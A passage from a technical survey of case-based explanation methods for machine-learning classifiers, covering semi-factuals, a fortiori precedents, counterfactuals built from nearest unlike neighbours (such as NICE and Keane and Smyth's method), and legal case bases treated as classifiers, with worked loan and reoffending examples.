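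- Sim-Miss picks the case most similar to the nearest unlike neighbour.
- Global-Sim does the same, but only considers cases that are more similar to the focus case than the nearest unlike neighbour is.
- Attr-Sim applies that comparison to each feature separately. It keeps the cases that pass on the most features, then picks the one most similar to the nearest unlike neighbour.

If several neighbours vote on the outcome, the nearest unlike neighbour may be on the focus applicant's side of the boundary, as when a single approved applicant is among a group of refused ones. Cummins and Bridge therefore use the most similar unlike case that is farther from the nearest case with the predicted outcome than the focus case is. They considered deleting stray cases like this approved applicant, but this can remove correct records of unusual people.

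In the loan example, the only approved applicant is D, who earned £38,000 and otherwise matches the focus applicant. All three versions pick A, the least persuasive case in the table. A passes every test because it is the most similar to D and is closer to the focus case than D is. But A earned less than the focus applicant, so A differs from her in the opposite direction from D.

For numbers, the Attr-Sim test checks a value's distance from the focus case but not its direction, so it is not equivalent to requiring a value between those of the focus case and the unlike neighbour, although Cummins and Bridge say it is. With a "between" test on income, only B and E would pass, and Attr-Sim would pick B, who is more similar to D. A denser case base would make this failure rarer, since some refused applicant would usually be closer to D than A is. Checking the direction as well removes the problem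 and takes almost no extra computation.

Cummins and Bridge tested the program on data from 127 people whom researchers had breathalysed in Dublin pubs one evening in 2005. They repeatedly split the data into 85 past cases and 42 focus cases. Sim-Miss failed to find a suitable case 20 per cent of the time, Attr-Sim 24 per cent and Global-Sim 41 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the utility method. When a method found none, the program used the nearest neighbour with the same outcome.

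Cummins and Bridge also asked 30 staff and students in their department which of two cases better convinced them of a correct prediction. Sim-Miss beat the utility method by 27 votes to 2, Attr-Sim beat it by 22 to 6, and Sim-Miss and Attr-Sim tied with 14 votes each. More than half of the participants already knew about the research, but the others voted in much the same way. Cummins and Bridge acknowledge that the utility curves may have been wrong for this data. The test compared ways of finding a borderline case and left out the fallback cases, so it can't show that borderline cases convince people better than nearest neighbours do.

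### When "even if" is true but proves nothing

An a fortiori precedent must be weaker for the outcome than the focus case wherever the two differ, but a semi-factual only has to have the same outcome. Poché and colleagues define a semi-factual as the farthest case with the same prediction. This definition does not use feature directions, so the farthest case can easily be stronger for the outcome than the focus case. If the case base contained a refused applicant who earned £5,000, a program could tell the focus applicant, "Even if you had earned only £5,000, the bank would still have refused you." This is surely true, but it gives her no reason to accept a refusal at £30,000.

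A semi-factual can also be false if the program takes it from a past case that differs on several features. Suppose the bank refused someone who wanted only £5,000 but earned £12,000 and owed £15,000. The low income and large debt may explain that refusal, so the bank might still have lent the focus applicant £5,000. The program should instead change only the amount on the focus applicant's own application and run it through the model. One of Aryal and Keane's requirements for a good semi-factual is that the unchanged outcome must not depend on subtle interactions with other features.

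### Do counterfactuals help to find good semi-factuals?

In 2023 Aryal and Keane compared the three versions of KLEOR, the local logistic regression and a simple baseline of their own, called Most Distant Neighbor (MDN). For each feature, MDN looks among the cases with the same outcome for one that is far from the focus case on that feature and similar on the others:

score = (share of features that match) + (difference on the chosen feature) / (largest difference available).

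The program computes this separately for cases above and below the focus case's value and shows the case with the highest score overall. Because it searches in both directions, it could well choose the applicant with £5,000.

MDN came first on three of six measures across seven data sets, with the local regression a close second. All three give higher scores to cases farther from the focus case, and one of them is MDN's own score. On three data sets, every case MDN chose differed from the focus case on three or more features, which makes the "even if" sentence clumsy.

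Aryal and Keane (2024), in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, then asked whether a program finds better semi-factuals if it uses a counterfactual as a guide, as KLEOR does. They tested eight methods on the same seven data sets. KLEOR, DiCE, PIECE and C2C-VAE used such a guide. DiCE generates counterfactuals, and they adjusted it to keep the outcome the same. PIECE changes the focus case's unusual features one by one and stops just before the outcome flips. C2C-VAE uses a neural network to blend the focus case with a case of the other class. Two of the four unguided methods were MDN, now with a larger bonus for matching features, and the local regression. The other two, DSER and S-GEN, generate new cases. DSER was designed to explain why a model declines to make a prediction, and S-GEN looks for changes that benefit the user.

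Guidance made no clear difference. Guided and unguided methods alternated in the overall ranking, and the top three places went to MDN, C2C-VAE and the local regression. None of them did well on everything:

| Rank among eight methods | MDN | C2C-VAE | Local regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the focus case | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Close to real data | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Clearly on the same side of the boundary | 1 | 7 | 4 |
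| Stable under small changes to the focus case | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Few features changed | 4 | 8 | 7 |

Methods that pick real past cases produced more plausible explanations than methods that generate new ones, as one would expect. The guided group was more stable because of C2C-VAE, PIECE and DiCE. Stability matters for fairness, since two nearly identical applicants should not get very different explanations.

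The benchmark didn't measure whether the chosen case is weaker for the outcome than the focus case. Its results therefore don't show which method produces the best a fortiori arguments, and MDN's first place is no reason to prefer it for that purpose. The benchmark also rewards both distance and a clear position inside the class, which makes a borderline case less likely to score well.

### Adding the reason

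An "even if" statement leads people to wonder what is keeping the outcome in place. In 2026 Aryal and Keane published a method that tries to tell them. Mark, the man in their example who asked for $20,000 and could have had $65,000, also learns that his fair credit score is the reason. The size of the loan is the key feature, and the credit score is what they call the hidden feature. Their program works as follows:

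1. Take each feature in turn as the key feature. Search for altered versions of the focus case that change it as much as possible and the other features as little as possible, while keeping the prediction and staying plausible given the data.
2. Create ten intermediate cases between the focus case and each altered version.
3. Use SHAP to measure how much each feature contributes to the prediction at every step, leaving out its interactions with other features.
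4. Choose the altered version in which the key feature's contribution falls most consistently. Name the feature whose contribution rises most consistently as the reason.

Aryal and Keane call this a seesaw pattern. They had found it in 9,175 (89 per cent) of 10,300 high-quality semi-factuals from the eight older methods. Across about 38,000 focus cases from five data sets, the new method produced the pattern almost every time on four data sets, and more often than the best of the older methods' results on all five. The method was designed to do this, so it is more informative that its explanations did not get worse in other ways. They changed fewer features and stayed more clearly within the predicted class on every data set, and on most they were also farther from the focus case and closer to real data.

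The seesaw is still weak evidence for the "because" in the explanation. In the formal definition, a feature's trend is its total change in contribution from start to finish. The program instead uses Kendall's tau, a statistic between −1 and 1 that depends only on how consistently the values rise or fall. A contribution that rises from 0.100 to 0.101 in ten equal steps therefore gets a 1, the highest possible value. A feature can also be the reason for a decision without its contribution rising. In a model that adds up weighted features, Mark's credit score would contribute the same amount at every loan size, and it could still be what gets him the larger loan. A direct test would be to lower his credit score in the $65,000 application and see whether the model refuses it.

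Aryal and Keane ran two studies, each with 15 people who judged 32 loan scenarios. In the first, participants chose the more useful of two explanations, which differed only in whether they included the hidden feature. They preferred the one that included it 69 per cent of the time for approved loans and 80 per cent for refused ones. The stronger preference for refusals makes sense, because learning that a smaller loan would also have been refused is little help without a reason. But no version gave a wrong or random reason, so people may have liked having any reason. In one sample scenario, the bank would have refused a customer even a tenth of the amount because she is 57. A participant could find that useful without knowing whether it is true, and a bank that gave this reason might have to defend it in court.

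The second study left out the reasons and compared semi-factuals that the method rated as good or bad. People preferred the good ones 69 to 31 per cent for approvals and 81 to 19 per cent for refusals. Aryal and Keane suggest that people may sense the hidden factor even when nobody mentions it. A simpler explanation is that participants chose the larger change, since the good versions also changed the key feature more.

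### Close decisions that look secure

Mark's explanation makes his approval sound very safe, since he could have borrowed more than three times as much. But it only covers larger loans. If the bank required a credit score of 545 for his original loan, his score of 550 was only five points above the minimum. Similarly, a refused applicant who hears that she would have been refused even half the loan may give up, although a small rise in income would have been enough for approval.

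Psychologists have found that "even if" statements affect people in this way. In an experiment that Aryal and Keane describe, Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne told people about a man who had an allergic reaction to a dessert. Those who read that he would have reacted even if he had chosen a different dessert considered his choice less of a cause of the reaction. Other work suggests that such statements discourage people from questioning an outcome.

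An a fortiori precedent can also hide a close decision. Cummins and Bridge imagine a classifier in which the three most similar past drinkers vote, weighted by similarity. Two were over the limit, with weights of 0.4 each, and one was under it, with a weight of 0.75, so "over the limit" wins by 0.8 to 0.75. If the program then cites someone who drank less and was still over the limit, the driver can't tell that the vote was nearly tied. Like a landmark, the cited case is also more likely than most to be mislabelled, because these methods select cases from the edge of a class. Cummins and Bridge suggest choosing a case moderately close to the boundary instead of the most extreme one, and showing a case for each outcome when the vote is close.

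Such warnings are useful because users should have less confidence in a prediction that is uncertain. Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005), in *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, gave users a confidence estimate along with the precedent. In a preliminary test, notes of caution appeared to damage users' confidence in the system, which may tempt builders to leave them out. To warn users, an explainer can print the model's margin beside every "even if" statement, together with the smallest change it has found that would reverse the outcome.

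## Building a counterfactual from a case with the other outcome

An "even if" statement tells a refused applicant which changes would not have helped her. To find changes that would have, a program can use the applications the bank approved. It can show her the approved application most similar to hers, or mix details from that application with her own until the model approves the result. Mixing requires fewer changes from her, but the result is no longer a real application.

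The following example has a new applicant and six features. To make the results easy to check, suppose the bank's model is a points system. It starts at 42 points and adds one for each £1,000 of income, two for each year in the current job and five for owning a home. It subtracts two for each £1,000 of debt, one for each £1,000 requested and six for each missed payment. The bank approves anyone with at least 50 points. The explainer has no access to these rules, but it can submit any application and get back the score.

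| | Income | Debt | Amount requested | Years in job | Missed payments | Home | Points | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus case | £32,000 | £9,000 | £15,000 | 2 | 2 | Rents | 33 | Refusal (predicted) |
| Case P | £40,000 | £4,000 | £15,000 | 5 | 0 | Rents | 69 | Approval |
| Case Q | £36,000 | £8,000 | £15,000 | 3 | 1 | Owns | 52 | Approval |
| Case R | £30,000 | £10,000 | £15,000 | 3 | 1 | Owns | 42 | Refusal |

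### The nearest unlike neighbour as it stands

The simplest method shows the applicant her nearest unlike neighbour, but which case that is depends on how the program measures distance. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) adds up one distance per feature. For a numerical feature, the distance is the difference between the two values divided by the feature's range. For a categorical feature, it is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't.

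Suppose the ranges are £50,000 for income, £20,000 for debt, 15 for years in the job and 4 for missed payments. The distance from the focus case to P is 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1.11. Q is closer on all four features, but Q owns a home, which adds 1 and brings the total to 1.45. P is therefore the nearest unlike neighbour, and the explanation is: "If you had earned £40,000, owed £4,000, spent five years in your job and missed no payments, the bank would have approved the loan."

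This measure treats the difference between renting and owning as equal to a £50,000 difference in income. The What-If Tool, a model-exploration program described by Wexler and colleagues in 2019, uses a different measure. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) report in *counterfactuals* that it divides numerical differences by the standard deviation instead of the range. When two cases differ in a category, it sets the distance to the probability that two cases picked at random would share a value. If half of all past applicants rent, that probability is 0.5. If each standard deviation is a fifth of the range, the distance to P is 5.55 and the distance to Q is 2.73, so Q becomes the nearest unlike neighbour. The explanation then lists five changes instead of four, including buying a home.

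Neither measure is obviously right, and neither accounts for how hard a change would be for the applicant. Dividing by the range also makes all ordinary differences in income look tiny if the training data include one millionaire. A builder can at least check whether the chosen neighbour stays the same under another reasonable measure, and show several neighbours if it does not. Dandl and colleagues' software can return any number of neighbours, which makes it more likely that one will suit the applicant.

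The program also needs a rule for what counts as the other outcome. The What-If Tool looks for a case with a different prediction, while Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, look for one with a different recorded label. A neighbour chosen by its recorded label alone may be someone the model would have refused. Brughmans and colleagues require the recorded label and the prediction to agree, which is the safest choice.

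An unaltered neighbour is a real case, but it includes every difference between the two people, even those that don't matter to the model. So the focus applicant can't tell whether she needed all four changes or just one or two.

### Reusing the difference between two other cases

Keane and Smyth wanted counterfactuals that differ from the focus case on at most two features. They first checked how many such counterfactuals already exist in 20 standard data sets by comparing every case with every case that had a different outcome. In nearly all of the data sets, fewer than 1 per cent of the pairs differed on one or two features. Most pairs differed on at least five.

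These percentages make such counterfactuals look rarer than they are, because a case needs only one suitable partner. In the blood-alcohol data, 1.5 per cent of about 19 million pairs differed on two features. That is roughly 285,000 suitable pairs, or an average of about 60 for each of the 9,291 cases. The counts also required exact matches, so two incomes that differed by a pound were treated as different. When Keane and Smyth treated nearly equal values as the same, just over 20 per cent of the cases in a data set on abalone, a type of shellfish, had a suitable partner. In a data set on liver disease, 4 per cent did.

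Their method uses the pairs that do exist as patterns for cases that have no partner:

1. Find all pairs of past cases that have different outcomes and differ on at most two features.
2. Choose the pair whose member with the focus case's outcome is most similar to the focus case.
3. Copy the focus case, but on the features that separate the pair, use the values of the member with the other outcome.
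4. Run the result through the model. If the prediction changes, the result is a counterfactual.
5. If it does not, try the values of other past cases with the desired outcome on those same features, starting with the nearest case. Stop when the prediction changes or there are no cases left.

In the example, Q and R form a pair. Both own a home, have been in their job for three years and missed one payment, and they asked for the same amount. The bank approved Q, who earned £6,000 more and owed £2,000 less than R. The program therefore gives the focus applicant Q's income and debt and changes nothing else. She scores only 39 points, because she has missed more payments than Q and doesn't own a home. The program then tries P's income and debt, which raise her score to 51. The explanation is now: "If you had earned £40,000 and owed £4,000, the bank would have approved the loan."

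Keane and Smyth measured the method's coverage on five data sets, that is, the share of cases for which a counterfactual with at most two changes was available. Past cases alone covered about 11 per cent on average. Copying values from the closest pair raised this to just over 40 per cent, and trying other cases' values raised it to just under 94 per cent. On a data set of 6,400 wines, 559 patterns were enough to raise coverage from 6 to almost 90 per cent.

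The counterfactuals from the closest pair were on average about 20 per cent farther from the focus case than the two cases in the data sets' natural pairs were from each other. After the second step, the figure was about 10 per cent. When both steps produced an answer and the program kept the closer one, the distance was shorter than in the natural pairs on all five data sets.

Smyth and Keane (2021), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, extended the method to draw on many pairs instead of one. If the pattern of income and debt fails, the program can try a pair that differs on missed payments and years in the job. Across ten data sets, this nearly doubled the 2020 method's coverage, to more than 80 per cent on each. It also cut the distance between the counterfactual and the focus case to about a third and tripled the share of features that appeared in the explanations. The variety still depended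 on the data, with only a quarter of the features ever changing on a credit data set, compared with more than 80 per cent on the abalone data.

If the new version nearly doubled coverage, the old one must have covered far less than 94 per cent in these tests. This is partly because Smyth and Keane used fewer pairs and set a stricter test for data with more than two outcomes. In 2020 any change of outcome had counted as a success, so for a wine any of six other outcomes would do. In 2021 the result had to have the same outcome as the past case that supplied the values. A loan decision has only one other outcome, so the 2020 average probably overstates the method's coverage for a bank. Brughmans and colleagues wrote their own version of the 2020 method and tested it on 40 data sets with two outcomes. Its coverage was 62.7 per cent for neural networks and 48.3 per cent for random forests, which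 combine many decision trees.

Smyth and Keane argue that values from real cases keep a counterfactual realistic, whereas other methods may produce one that requires a seller's house to have 2.32 bedrooms. But two real values can still be impossible in combination. If the program copied "20 years in the same job" into a 25-year-old's application, the applicant could not meet the condition.

### Copying one value at a time

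NICE (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations), a method by Brughmans and colleagues, needs no pairs and doesn't limit the number of changes. It first finds the focus case's nearest unlike neighbour that the model classifies correctly. For each feature on which the two differ, it makes a trial version of the focus case with the neighbour's value for that feature. It keeps the version with the highest reward and stops if the prediction has changed. Otherwise it repeats the process with the remaining features.

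The builder chooses one of three reward functions:

- **Sparsity** rewards the version whose score moves farthest towards the other outcome, which tends to keep the number of changes low.
- **Proximity** divides that movement by the distance the change adds.
- **Plausibility** multiplies the movement by the improvement in how typical the version looks. An autoencoder measures this. It is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild the training cases, and it makes larger errors on unusual ones.

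The focus applicant differs from P on four features. The table shows her score after the first value is copied, and the points gained per unit of distance.

| Value copied from P | Points afterwards | Points gained | Distance added | Gain per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of £40,000 | 41 | 8 | 0.16 | 50 |
| Debt of £4,000 | 43 | 10 | 0.25 | 40 |
| Five years in job | 39 | 6 | 0.20 | 30 |
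| No missed payments | 45 | 12 | 0.50 | 24 |

With the sparsity reward, the program first removes the missed payments, which brings her to 45 points, and then copies P's debt, which brings her to 55. With the proximity reward, it copies P's income and then P's debt, which brings her to 51. Both answers involve two changes, but she can't undo a missed payment. If the builder locks that feature, the sparsity reward also leads to the answer with income and debt.

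Keane and Smyth's method gave this answer too, but only because P's values happened to be enough. If P had earned £38,000, P's values would have brought the focus applicant to only 49 points. The method would have failed because it had no more approved applicants to try. NICE would have copied a third value and succeeded.

NICE can always reach the other outcome because, if copying only some of the neighbour's values doesn't change the prediction, it eventually copies all those that differ. The result is the neighbour itself, which the model has already given the other outcome. Dandl and colleagues point out that this guarantee requires at least one correctly classified case with the desired prediction. The guarantee can also fail if features are locked, because the program may then be unable to turn the focus case into the neighbour.

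NICE doesn't guarantee the smallest change. Once the missed payments are gone, a debt of £6,500 would be low enough for approval, but the program can only copy P's £4,000. It also never restores an original value, even if later changes make the copied one unnecessary. A builder can fix this second problem by trying the original values again at the end, one at a time, and keeping each one that still leaves the application approved.

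The plausibility reward has a flaw as printed. If a change moves the score in the wrong direction and makes the case less typical, both factors are negative, so their product is positive and the program would reward the change.

Dandl and colleagues also let NICE continue after its first success and return every successful version. With four differences, it creates 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 versions. With the sparsity reward, six of the ten would get the applicant her loan, so she could choose the easiest. One of the six has no missed payments and five years in the job.

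Brughmans and colleagues compared NICE with six other methods on 40 data sets, using 200 focus cases from each and two types of model. For each focus case, they ranked ten methods, counting four versions of NICE separately. The table gives the results for neural networks. Lower ranks are better, and "No copying" means the program shows the neighbour unaltered.

| | Coverage | Rank for few changes | Rank for closeness | Rank for typicality |
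|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, no copying | 100% | 5.17 | 5.10 | 3.10 |
| NICE, sparsity | 100% | 1.42 | 1.86 | 4.07 |
| NICE, proximity | 100% | 1.67 | 1.72 | 4.15 |
| NICE, plausibility | 100% | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.27 |
| Keane and Smyth's method | 62.7% | 4.39 | 5.34 | 6.66 |

The unaltered neighbour was the most typical but required many changes, while the counterfactuals built with the sparsity and proximity rewards required fewer changes but were less typical. Unaltered neighbours were also more robust to a change of model. When Brughmans and colleagues ran the neural networks' counterfactuals through a random forest, 94 per cent of the unaltered neighbours still had the desired outcome, compared with 68 per cent of the results from the sparsity reward.

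This table understates how well Keane and Smyth's method performs. The method never changes more than two features, yet it ranks below three versions of NICE for changing few features, mainly because every case without an explanation counted as last place. That scoring is fair for a bank that must explain every refusal, but it is a poor measure of the quality of the explanations the method does find.

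Brughmans and colleagues had such users in mind. In the United States, lenders have to give reasons when they turn down credit. Belgian customs processes about 9.5 declarations a second. An officer who gets no explanation for a fraud warning may wrongly conclude that the model is unsure. On the neural networks, NICE took between 4 and 81 milliseconds per case, depending on the version of NICE, while DiCE took over two minutes. DiCE could have been faster with access to the models' internals, but Brughmans and colleagues gave no method that access.

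In one of their examples, a model predicts that a 52-year-old saleswoman who works 60 hours a week earns less than $50,000 a year. Her nearest unlike neighbour is 54, works 50 hours and has capital gains of $5,178. With the sparsity and proximity rewards, the counterfactual changes only her capital gains, and with the plausibility reward it also makes her two years older. If she saw the unaltered neighbour, she might think that working less would raise her income.

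### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, applied four methods to car insurance, aiming to lower a driver's predicted number of claims. They tested the methods on 1,000 drivers from artificial data modelled on a Canadian scheme that tracks driving behaviour. The methods were the nearest neighbour, NICE, DiCE and MOC, which combines and mutates candidate answers to balance several goals at once.

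| | Prediction meets target | Features changed | Distance from driver | Distance to nearest past case | Seconds per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 100% | 1.48 | 0.164 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| NICE | 100% | 1.22 | 0.135 | 0.008 | 2.46 |
| MOC | 74% | 1.09 | 0.122 | 0.003 | 0.71 |
| DiCE | 100% | 1.60 | 0.177 | 0.013 | 2.32 |

NICE again needed fewer changes than the nearest neighbour. MOC needed the fewest and stayed closest to real cases, but it missed the target a quarter of the time. The "nearest neighbour" here can't be an unaltered case, because its distance to the nearest past case would be zero. Fernandes Machado and Huang had adapted the method to keep the features a driver can't change.

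The test was also easy, because drivers could change only three things: when they drove in the rush hour (four options), whether they ever accelerated very hard, and whether they ever braked very hard. That makes 16 combinations, so a program could try all 15 alternatives for each driver and pick the best.

Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, compared 14 methods on 18 data sets and found that none was best at everything. One was SACE, a case-based method they attribute to Keane and Smyth's 2020 paper. Its counterfactuals fitted the data best but were much farther from the focus case than those of other methods. One would expect this pattern from unaltered neighbours, so SACE may not follow the two-feature procedure closely.

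The same name can refer to different procedures in this field, so a builder has to check which one a benchmark ran before relying on it. The "NICE" in Furman and colleagues' software estimates how common a case is and is unrelated to Brughmans and colleagues' NICE. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) compares its method with the latter, but its version copies features in a fixed order of importance instead of choosing the best one at each step. It also includes the nearest training case with the desired outcome, under the name FACE.

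*Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) reports that a nearest-neighbour method also produces highly plausible counterfactuals when the focus case has missing values. It suggests that this is because the method relies on real data points.

### Where past cases are few

All these methods work best when many similar people have received the other outcome. Where data are sparse, the nearest unlike neighbour may be far away, and the model's predictions rest on little evidence. Fernandes Machado and Huang describe a driver for whom the model predicted an annual claim frequency of 22 per cent. If she stopped accelerating hard, the prediction would fall to 18 per cent, meeting the target of less than 20 per cent. But an upper limit at 80 per cent confidence, based on past drivers' outcomes, was still 35 per cent.

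They then accepted only recommendations for which this upper limit also met the target. Depending on the method, between 0.2 and 3.8 per cent passed. The accepted recommendations changed an average of 2.69 of the three available features, up from 1.40, so at least 69 per cent of them changed all three. On real flood insurance claims, the requirement was impossible to meet. Some of this uncertainty would remain even with more data, since a careful driver can still have an accident.

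Zhu and colleagues treat these two sources of uncertainty differently. If a prediction is uncertain because there are too few similar cases, they withhold the explanation and tell the user why. If there are many similar cases with mixed outcomes, they show the nearest unlike neighbour, which is likely to be close. Their experiments confirmed that unlike neighbours were closer where outcomes were more mixed, though this is almost true by definition.

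Withholding an explanation is honest, but it conflicts with Brughmans and colleagues' requirement that every prediction have one. A lender can't refuse someone credit and then decline to give reasons on the grounds that the model has too little data on people like her. The lack of similar cases is a good reason for a person to review the decision.

Rare outcomes cause a related problem. If a bank approves very few applicants, the same handful of people will serve as the neighbour for everyone else, and their peculiarities will shape every explanation. If the model doesn't correctly predict the rare outcome for any training case, NICE has no neighbour to start from. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey of methods for data recorded over time, such as heart traces, warns that relying on nearest neighbours can favour common patterns and miss rare but valid alternatives.

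*From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) builds counterfactuals for heart diagnoses from typical recordings of each diagnosis. In one version of the method, only 13 per cent of the counterfactuals for the rarest diagnosis, an enlarged heart muscle, had the intended result, compared with 65 to 99 per cent for the other four. Two simpler versions succeeded every time for all five diagnoses, so rarity wasn't the only cause. The less successful version was designed to align the recordings and change less of the trace, and it had fewer examples of the rare diagnosis to work with.

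One response is to invent more cases with the rare outcome. *Augmenting The Weather* (2025) does this to improve predictions of crop growth in unusual climates. It reuses the differences between matched pairs, much as Keane and Smyth did, to turn common cases into artificial rare ones. These cases may help train a model, but nobody observed their outcomes, so an explainer shouldn't present them as past cases.

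It is also unclear how many features an explanation may change. Keane and Smyth's limit of two comes from a 1987 experiment in which people learning unfamiliar categories preferred items that differed on a single feature. They acknowledge that nobody had tested the limit specifically for explanations of AI. Smyth and Keane also tried a limit of three and found similar trends in coverage, distance and variety. Brughmans and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can handle five to nine pieces of information at once, but also studies in which users preferred more complex explanations.

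The number of changes depends heavily on the search method. In the breast cancer study, a search in the style of Wachter and colleagues changed 61.6 features on average, far too many to be useful. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) compares DiCE, which tries to keep the number of changes low, with a method that finds the features to change by formally analyzing the model. For models made of many decision trees, the formal method changed no more features than DiCE in at least half of the cases on 20 of 21 data sets. For neural networks, it did so on 17 of 21.

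A fixed limit can also rule out the best advice. Most of the recommendations that passed Fernandes Machado and Huang's stricter test changed three features, so a limit of two would have removed them. The number of features changed is also a poor measure of effort. Earning £17,000 more changes only one feature, but the focus applicant might find it harder than borrowing £3,000 less, paying off £3,000 of debt and earning £8,000 more.

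## Reading the required changes off the precedents

NICE runs a series of altered applications through the model to find which of a neighbour's values to copy. If the features have directions, a program can find a sufficient set of changes without running the model. It takes a precedent with the other outcome and applies the test for whether a precedent forces an outcome. This method follows from the definitions of the result model, so it is supported by a short proof rather than an experiment.

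### From relevant differences to changes

Let *F* be the focus case, *t* the outcome that the model did not predict for it, and *G* a precedent with outcome *t*.

1. List the relevant differences between *F* and *G* for outcome *t*.
2. On those features, replace *F*'s values with *G*'s.
3. Leave the other features alone, and call the result *F*′.

*G* then forces *t* for *F*′. If a feature *d* is on the list, then *F*′(*d*) = *G*(*d*), and every value is at least as strong as itself. If *d* is not on the list, then *F*′(*d*) = *F*(*d*), which is at least as strong for *t* as *G*(*d*), because otherwise *d* would be on the list. So *G* ⪯ₜ *F*′, which is the definition of forcing.

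The list is also the shortest possible for this precedent. *G* forces *t* for an altered case only if that case is at least as strong as *G* on every feature, so any such case must differ from *F* on everything listed.

In the reoffending example, the model rates a 35-year-old with four prior offences, (35, 4), as high-risk. The two low-risk precedents are (30, 1) and (45, 4). The only relevant difference from (30, 1) is the number of priors, so the altered case is (35, 1), and this offender would have counted as low-risk with one prior offence instead of four. The only relevant difference from (45, 4) is age, so the offender would also have counted as low-risk at 45.

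Showing (30, 1) unaltered would have suggested that the offender also needed to be five years younger. This is misleading because a lower age favours high risk. The a fortiori test drops the age difference because the focus case's age already supports low risk more strongly than the age in (30, 1) does.

The disadvantage is that the list can include more changes than the model requires. In the bank's points system, P was stronger than the focus applicant on four features, so the method returns all four changes. The applicant would get the loan if she matched P on income and debt alone. The method can't determine this from P's approval, because a single approval doesn't show how far the application was above the threshold.

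A program looking for the smallest changes can skip every precedent that is not a landmark. Suppose the case base also contained a low-risk 50-year-old with two priors. The focus case would have to match both values, whereas (45, 4), which forces low risk for that person, requires only an age of 45. In general, if a landmark *H* forces the outcome of *G*, then *G* is at least as strong as *H* for *t* on every feature. Wherever *F* is at least as strong as *G*, it is therefore also at least as strong as *H*, so every feature on *H*'s list is also on *G*'s. On those features, *H*'s values are no stronger than *G*'s, so *H* never requires a bigger change.

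### Forced one way, undecided, forced the other way

A change can free the focus case from the high-risk precedents without making it low-risk:

| Change to (35, 4) | Do precedents force high risk? | Do precedents force low risk? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, (40, 3) does | No |
| Two priors | No | No |
| One prior | No | Yes, (30, 1) does |
| Aged 41 to 44 | No | No |
| Aged 45 | No | Yes, (45, 4) does |

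The possible cases therefore fall into three zones: forced to high risk, undecided, and forced to low risk. With two priors, the offender would be in the undecided zone. An explainer could truthfully tell him that the precedent (40, 3) would no longer force his case to high risk, but not that he would have been classified as low-risk.

Leaving the high-risk zone can also be harder than the example suggests. The altered case must be less risky than each high-risk precedent that forces the outcome, on at least one feature. Only one such precedent applies to (35, 4), but all three apply to a 28-year-old with eight priors. If his priors were reduced to six, (35, 7) would no longer apply, but (30, 2) and (40, 3) still would. To reach the low-risk zone, a case needs only one low-risk precedent that forces the low-risk outcome, and if the case base is consistent, no high-risk precedent can then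 apply.

The precedents alone cannot settle the undecided cases. A classifier that rates people as low-risk unless a precedent forces high risk reproduces all five precedents and respects the feature directions. So does one that rates people as high-risk unless a precedent forces low risk, yet the two disagree about every undecided case. The explainer therefore has to run (35, 2) through the model. If the model rates it as low-risk, "two priors instead of four" is a correct counterfactual and a smaller change than any precedent can support, but the only evidence for it is the model's output.

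The precedents still narrow the search. In the original loan example, cases B and D put the required income between £36,000 and £38,000. A program can find the threshold to the nearest pound in at most 11 runs by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range.

If the precedents are the classifier, there is no separate model to query, so the builder must choose a default outcome. Peters and colleagues use the more common outcome in their experiments. They also suggest choosing the outcome whose worst consequences are more acceptable, or following a principle such as the presumption of innocence. The choice affects the explanations. In the example, two priors would be few enough for the offender if the default were low risk, but not if it were high risk.

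### Case bases as classifiers

*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) expresses the three zones as the outputs of a classifier: 1 if the plaintiff wins, 0 if the defendant wins, and "?" if either decision would be consistent with the precedents. The classifier uses yes-or-no factors and must give an output for every combination of them. It must also satisfy two-way monotonicity, which applies the a fortiori principle to wins for either side.

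They proved that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier of this kind reproduces all its precedents. For a consistent case base, they construct the classifier by giving each situation its forced outcome, or "?" if it has none. Reproducing the precedents of an inconsistent case base would require the classifier to give some situation both outcomes, which is impossible.

This result lets them apply definitions from research on classifiers to legal precedents. A contrastive explanation, for example, is a smallest set of facts whose reversal would change the output. Because "?" also counts as an output, reversing those facts may only make the case undecided. A builder who adopts this definition should check which output the change produces before promising anyone a different outcome.

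Liu and colleagues use the same two trade secrets disputes as Prakken and Ratsma. In case 2, the defendant had bribed an employee and won. According to Liu and colleagues, the plaintiff would have won if the defendant had also deceived the plaintiff. This one change is enough because they use Horty's reason model and assume that the court in case 1 based its decision on the deception alone. In the result model, the security measures in case 1 are also a relevant difference, so the plaintiff in case 2 would have needed both the deception and the security measures to win. Training data don't record reasons, so an explainer has to list all the relevant differences.

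They also define abductive explanations, which are facts that guarantee an outcome whatever the other facts are. In case 1, the deception and the absence of any way to reverse-engineer the product are enough to guarantee that the plaintiff wins. This supports an "even if" statement, that the plaintiff would have won even if there had been no security measures.

All of this assumes that we already know which outcome each factor favours. Follow-up research uses counterfactual reasoning to test whether a feature consistently favours one outcome, favours neither, or favours different outcomes in different situations, as rain does in the jogging example. This research first has to assign plausible outcomes to undecided cases, but an explainer can get those outcomes from the model. It could therefore use a similar test to look for features that don't consistently favour one outcome.

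*Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) adds the courts' rules to these classifiers, including rules that lead from facts to intermediate conclusions. A counterfactual could then concern an intermediate conclusion instead of a fact, though this again requires more information than ordinary training data contain.

### When some facts are missing

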